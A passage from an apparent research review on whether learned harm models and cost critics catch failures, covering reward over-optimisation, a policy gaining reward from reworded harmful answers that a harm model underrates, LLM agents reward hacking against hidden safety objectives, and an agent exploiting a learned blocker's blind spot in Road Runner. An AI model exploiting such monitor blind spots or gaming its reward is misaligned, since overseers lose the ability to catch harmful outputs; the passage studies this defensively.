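The experiments on over-optimisation, retraining and ensembles used reward models, and none trained a policy under a limit on harm. Unlike a reward model, a harm model needs a correct zero point as well as a correct ranking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could shift their reward scores so that the original policy averaged zero, because adding a constant to every reward does not change how policies rank. But if a harm model's scores are all 2 points too low, a policy that appears to meet a limit of −3 can have a true average of −1, which is over the limit.

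Harm models also learn from rarer examples. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the reward model could learn from every pair which answer was better. In Dai and colleagues' third round, five pairs in six contained only safe answers, which carry little information about what makes an answer dangerous. The early rounds contain most of the clearly harmful answers, so old data may be more valuable for a harm model than the simulation suggests. An experiment could check this by training one harm model on pooled data and another on the same amount of recent data, then comparing their errors on harmful answers alone.

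A cost limit should reduce one kind of over-optimisation. A policy that maximises reward gains from every overrated answer throughout training, whereas $\lambda$ decreases once the average harm score is below the limit, which weakens the incentive to lower the score further. But the policy can still gain reward from helpful answers whose harm the harm model underestimates. Suppose a harmful answer earns 2 more reward than a refusal, $\lambda$ is 1, and the harm scores are +10 for the answer and −5 for the refusal. The penalty outweighs the extra reward, so the policy refuses. If a reworded version of the harmful answer also scores −5, the policy gains 2 by giving it, and $\lambda$ does not increase because the average harm score is unchanged.

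Errors on safe answers can also allow more harmful ones. In the earlier example, safe answers scored −5 and 13% of answers could be unsafe. If the policy learns a style that lowers the score of safe answers to −8 without making them safer, 28% of answers can be unsafe while the average stays at −3. Limiting the share of answers with a positive score would prevent this, but it would still allow harmful answers with a negative score.

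Fresh labels do not guarantee a correction either. Unlike a gold model, which labels every pair consistently, people can miss harm or prefer answers that only appear to match what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this second source of over-optimisation as the main limitation of their study. If crowdworkers cannot recognise a subtly dangerous set of instructions, a harm model retrained on their labels will learn to score it as safe.

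For some constraints, a program can record the cost directly. *LACONIC* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the length of a language model's answers. A program can count words or tokens, so there is no harm model to exploit. A program can also log what language model agents do, such as deleting a file. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows the limits of this approach in small simulated worlds. Without any training on the tasks, leading models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on hidden safety objectives. A constraint on recorded events would have helped only if the designer had thought to record the right ones.

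## Whether the predictor goes blind to new kinds of failure

A cost critic learns about danger from one policy's mistakes, so it may give no warning of mistakes that this policy never makes. If so, it will miss failures by other policies, or under changed conditions, more often than a critic trained on the same amount of more varied data. A miss is a failure that the critic rated below its warning threshold until it was too late to prevent. A fair test compares the two critics at the same rate of false alarms, because a critic can miss fewer failures just by giving more warnings.

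### Blindness, bias and forgetting

Suppose robot A, the delivery robot, always takes corners slowly, so nearly all its falls happen on the ramp. Robot B, in the same building, takes corners fast and falls both there and on the ramp. The table gives invented results for two critics on 100 of robot B's falls, 50 on the ramp and 50 at corners.

| Critic's training data | Ramp falls missed | Corner falls missed | All falls missed |
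|---|---|---|---|
| Trips by robot A | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% |
| The same number of trips, by several robots | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 25% |

The critic trained on robot A's trips fails to predict corner falls, but it may still predict robot A's own cost exactly, since robot A never takes corners fast. Comparing predicted with measured cost would not reveal the problem. A critic that estimates every risk at half its true value is wrong on average, but it flags the right actions if the designer also halves the threshold. The critic trained on varied data is slightly worse on the ramp because it had fewer ramp trips to learn from, so more varied data is not automatically better for the policy the critic constrains.

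A critic can also miss a danger because it has forgotten how to recognize it. If an earlier saved copy of the critic flagged the danger, the critic has forgotten it; otherwise, the critic never learned it.

How a critic rates a new danger depends on how it generalises. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) kept a table of catastrophic mistakes and blocked any action that appeared in it. If the records are correct, no agent that uses the table repeats a recorded mistake, even one that another agent made. But the table cannot flag a mistake that no agent has made yet. Shperberg and colleagues note that a neural network trained on the same records could recognise new mistakes, though it might also block safe actions or allow known mistakes again. They suggest combining the network with the table. A cost critic is likewise a network trained on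 past records, so it may recognise some new dangers, but nothing guarantees that it will recognise any particular one.

### An improving policy and a fixed judge

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the closest recent evidence, although its judge did not learn. A simulated robot arm had to place a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, judged from the final camera image whether the arm had succeeded. In one common failure, called a hover, the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor.

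The policy chose the settings of a scripted controller, such as where and how high to release the cube. After each round of 100 attempts, Guan and colleagues refitted the policy to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. They did not use the judge's verdicts in training. For comparison, they also ran an untrained policy and one refitted to all attempts. The table shows averages over 20 random seeds.

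| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge missed | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Missed hovers per 100 attempts | 5.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

Training on successes made the policy safer and left fewer undetected failures, but the judge missed a larger share of the remaining hovers. The camera was low in front of the tray, so the rim could hide the gap beneath a cube that the arm held low. In a separate test, the judge missed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. The share of hovers below the rim rose from 31% before training to 53% after.

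The judge's accuracy at a given height hardly changed. If its miss rates above and below the rim had stayed the same as for the untrained policy, the trained policy's mix of heights would have produced an overall miss rate of 48%. The actual rate, pooled over all seeds, was 49%. A rising miss rate is therefore not enough to show that training on a policy's data made a critic worse at detecting failures, and a fair test has to give both critics the same failures.

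A deliberately varied test set can also fail to reveal a blind spot. Before the training experiments, Guan and colleagues tested the judge on 15 types of tray placement in each of 12 scenes. The judge missed no failures from this camera, because every hover in the set was above the rim.

The effect may be specific to this controller. It used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so learning to release lower also made it hover lower. Refitting the policy to all attempts also produced more than half of the increase in the miss rate. Guan and colleagues showed the effect for one judge, one task and one camera, and they caution that a neural policy might not show it.

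A cost critic trained on the same attempts would have had one advantage over the judge, because the simulator would have labelled every hover as a failure. But each run with the trained policy contained only 4 to 15 hovers, compared with about 80 for the untrained policy, so the critic would have had the fewest examples when the remaining failures were hardest to recognise.

### The learned blocker and an agent that got past it

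Saunders and colleagues tested whether a predictor trained on one agent's mistakes works for others. They trained the predictor on human interventions in Pong, then applied it to agents that had not supplied its data. Some had a different network design, one used a different learning algorithm, and one had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The predictor blocked every attempt these agents made to enter the zone. However, the catastrophe in Pong is very simple, which Saunders and colleagues give as the reason 120 examples were enough.

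The blocker did worse in Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases the player. Saunders and colleagues counted every life lost on the first level as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat that level and score more than it would on the second, so the reward encouraged the deaths that the blocker had to prevent.

Deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to move along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no blocker. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

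They then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without a blocker. Since they added no new frames, wrong labels probably caused much of the failure. Road Runner is therefore weaker evidence that the predictor misses new kinds of failure than it first appears, although the corrected blocker still didn't prevent every death.

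The blocker also stopped learning when the human supervision ended. A critic that kept training on the agent's data would soon have had many examples of deaths in that corner, since 100,000 frames at 0.005 deaths per frame contain 500 deaths. When the policy acts on an underestimate of the cost, the resulting data corrects the estimate, so continued training should remove the blind spots that the current policy exploits. Blind spots that the policy has not reached remain, and they become dangerous when the policy or its surroundings change.

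### Predictors that learned from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence against the claim that the predictor goes blind to new kinds of failure. The researchers used the failures of weaker agents to find those of a stronger one. They tested agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a given starting pose, and agents trained to drive a simulated car around a track without hitting a wall. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so its own failures would have given a predictor very little to learn from.

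Earlier versions of the same agents had failed much more often. Uesato and colleagues collected the outcomes from training, leaving out the earliest part, when the agents failed very often. They trained a network to predict failure from the starting pose or track shape, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

The search drew 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 tracks), ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The baselines were random testing and replay, which reran the starting conditions of failures from training, most recent first. The table gives the median number of episodes to a failure, with the range over five agents in brackets.

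| Task | Predictor | Random testing | Replay of old failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | None found |

In the median case, the predictor needed 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car. For the humanoid, this cut the search from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

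Replay found no failure for one of the five humanoid agents, and the upper figure of 220,000 includes the random testing that followed. Uesato and colleagues explain that an agent may learn to handle the cases it once failed and still fail on others. The driving result is less informative because the agents had trained on sharper bends than the test contained, so fewer than 20 of the old tracks were possible test cases. The humanoid result shows more clearly that the predictor had learned something general about difficult poses, since a list of old failures was far less useful than the predictor.

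Uesato and colleagues illustrate why this can work by splitting the true failure probability into two factors:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ describes how difficult the starting condition $x$ is, and $h$ how prone the agent $\theta$ is to failure. If an earlier agent fails 1,000 times as often, the same number of episodes gives 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The search needs only the ranking of starting conditions, which depends on $g$ alone, so it works even if the estimate of $h$ is far off.

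Real failures do not divide neatly into old and new, but the method relies on new failures resembling old ones. Uesato and colleagues state that it is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier agents. The experiments therefore show that the final agents shared at least some kinds of failure with earlier ones, but not how the predictor would handle an entirely new kind.

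A fast search also tests only the highest predictions. If one familiar type of failure is still present, the search can succeed while the predictor rates every other type as safe. In a second experiment, Uesato and colleagues tested coverage more directly by using the predictor to estimate the agent's total failure rate. They sampled starting conditions with higher predicted risk more often, then gave each failure an importance weight to correct for this. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 under random testing. For driving, they needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000.

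Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictor covered all the possible failures, because a type it greatly undersampled would receive huge weights and make the estimate unstable. But if the test almost never samples a type, the estimate can look stable and still be too low. A predictor that missed half of all failures would give about half the true rate, which is still within a factor of three. Uesato and colleagues also report a clear advantage at other tolerances, which makes such a large omission less likely, but a failure mode that caused 1% of falls could easily go unnoticed.

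The humanoid predictor also had some protection against missing new kinds of failure. It based each prediction on the most similar poses in its training data, and for a pose unlike any of them, the predicted risk moved towards one half. Because the true risk was about one in 100,000, an unfamiliar pose would go to the top of the search list. An ordinary cost critic has no such default and may predict almost no risk in an unfamiliar state.

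The agents in these experiments never trained against the predictor, so nothing pushed them towards its mistakes. A policy under a cost limit does face that pressure, as the Road Runner agent did.

### Gathering failures before the task

Causing failures on purpose, where they do little harm, gives a critic a wider range of experience to learn from. Safe RLHF did this for a language model with red-team prompts. In robotics, Srinivasan and colleagues train the agent and its safety critic on an easier task, in which failures are tolerable, before moving the agent to the real one. The learning algorithm rewards varied behaviour in this first phase. The agent also deliberately takes actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, because these show most clearly where the boundary should be.

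Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on changed tasks. A simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then had to reach 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5% of the time with the safety critic and about three times as often without it. They also report safe transfer when they increased the friction of the robot's feet by 25%. When a simulated hand had to turn a cube further than before, the critic became too cautious, so the hand dropped the cube less often but did worse at the task. None of these changes made the critic dangerously blind, but they were all moderate.

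A remark in their appendix seems to contradict the blindness claim. They report that training the critic on a small buffer of recent runs, instead of the agent's whole history, "seems to estimate the failure probabilities better", but they give no figures. The recent runs made the data more on-policy, though the critic's targets still used actions from the policy without its safety filter. The improvement is likely because reckless behaviour in old runs makes even cautious actions look unsafe.

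A critic can give better estimates for the current policy and still miss other policies' failures. In the invented example, the critic trained on robot A's trips did better than the other critic on the ramp but worse at corners. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their critic on failures by unrelated policies. Their safety guarantee assumes that the first phase covers every state and action the agent will encounter later, and they leave unfamiliar inputs to future work.

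In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) collect the failures with simple scripted policies. For navigation tasks, the script starts the agent in various places and steers it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm must lift one block without toppling the others, the script guides the arm to the block and adds random movements as the arm gets close. A safety critic and a separate recovery policy first learn from these records, then continue to learn during the task. The recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk of the next action is too high.

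On the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed each source of experience in turn. Performance dropped far more without the scripted failures than without updates during the task. The usual dataset had 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. On this task, data from other policies' failures was more useful than the policy's own later data. Removing either source changed the recovery policy as well as the critic, so the comparison does not show how much the critic alone contributed.

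In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger but the robot could not avoid it. This is evidence against missed predictions as the main cause of failure in these experiments. However, the warning may have come too late to be useful, and the scripts had already produced the types of failure that the tasks were designed to include.

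Saunders and colleagues also suggest seeking out catastrophes early, either with an agent that explores aggressively or with one trained in simulation to cause them. These methods cover only the failures that their designers or agents produce.

### Recent tests of cost critics

Recent work has tested safety critics under changed conditions, but has not tested how varied training data affects them. Ju and colleagues compared two critics for a four-legged robot. One predicts safety from the state alone and relies on a standard model of how the robot moves, while the other also takes the action as an input. When the robot's real dynamics differed greatly from the standard model, the state-only critic could intervene unnecessarily or miss an imminent fall, depending on the direction of the mismatch. The critic that included the action was more reliable under pushes and changed dynamics. A critic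 can therefore miss failures under new conditions because its inputs leave out relevant information, even if its training data are varied.

Disagreement between critics might reveal a blind spot before an accident does. *BCPPO* (2026) measured how well disagreement in an ensemble of cost critics separated steps in which an agent hit a boundary from other steps. In a pair with one step of each kind, the step with the hit had greater disagreement about 87% of the time. This figure comes from seven of 15 policies, because the other eight had either no steps with hits or no steps without them. Disagreement correlated only weakly with the cost of a step (0.11). The paper also trained new critics on 70% of the episodes and tested them on the rest, but the training and test episodes came from the same policies.

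*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* comes closer to a swap of policies, since its critics were trained on a safety policy's data and then judged a different policy's actions. To vary the data, episodes in the first phase could start anywhere in the state space, but the number of later mistakes on the pole-balancing task still depended heavily on that phase's random seed. Varied starting states evidently did not ensure that every critic learned about the dangerous states. The paper does not compare these data with an equally large but narrower dataset.

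### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to directly compare critics trained on one policy's data with critics trained on the same amount of more varied data. To run one, researchers would train perhaps ten policies separately, with different seeds, algorithms or rewards, and train a cost critic for each. They would train other critics on mixed data from several policies, leaving out the policy used for testing. They would then freeze all the policies and critics, swap the critics between policies and count the failures each critic missed.

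The mixed data should contain as many steps as each policy's own data, but it would probably contain more failures because some of the policies would be less safe. A second version with equal numbers of failures would show whether variety itself helps or only helps because it brings more examples of harm.

The critics must also predict the same quantity. A cost critic for robot A predicts the cost if robot A acts from now on. If robot B stumbles and falls where robot A would have recovered, robot A's critic was right to predict a low risk. In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment before robot B's fall, repeat its action and let robot A's policy take over. If robot A keeps falling across repeated runs, a low prediction was wrong. The critic trained on mixed data can learn the same quantity by using robot A's next actions in its bootstrapped targets.

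To distinguish a miss rate of 50% from one of 30%, each critic must be tested on about 90 independent failures (for 80% power at the 5% significance level). If failures were as rare as the humanoid's, random testing would take about ten million episodes to find that many, and the search by Uesato and colleagues would take about 3,000. But that search favours failures that a learned predictor already rates as risky, so it could hide the blindness the experiment is meant to detect. Scripted failures like those of Thananjeyan and colleagues, or agents trained to cause catastrophes, would make a fairer test, because no critic would influence which failures occur. The experiment also needs several critics for each type of data, because there were large differences between seeds in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*.

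The same critics could then be tested with changed friction, with disturbed actions, and with a policy that trains against them. In the last test, some critics should stay frozen, as the Road Runner blocker did, and others should keep learning. The number of failures before a learning critic flags the new danger would measure the harm caused by missing it at first. The claim would be wrong if, at the same false-alarm rate, critics trained on one policy's data missed no more of the other policies' failures than critics trained on mixed data.
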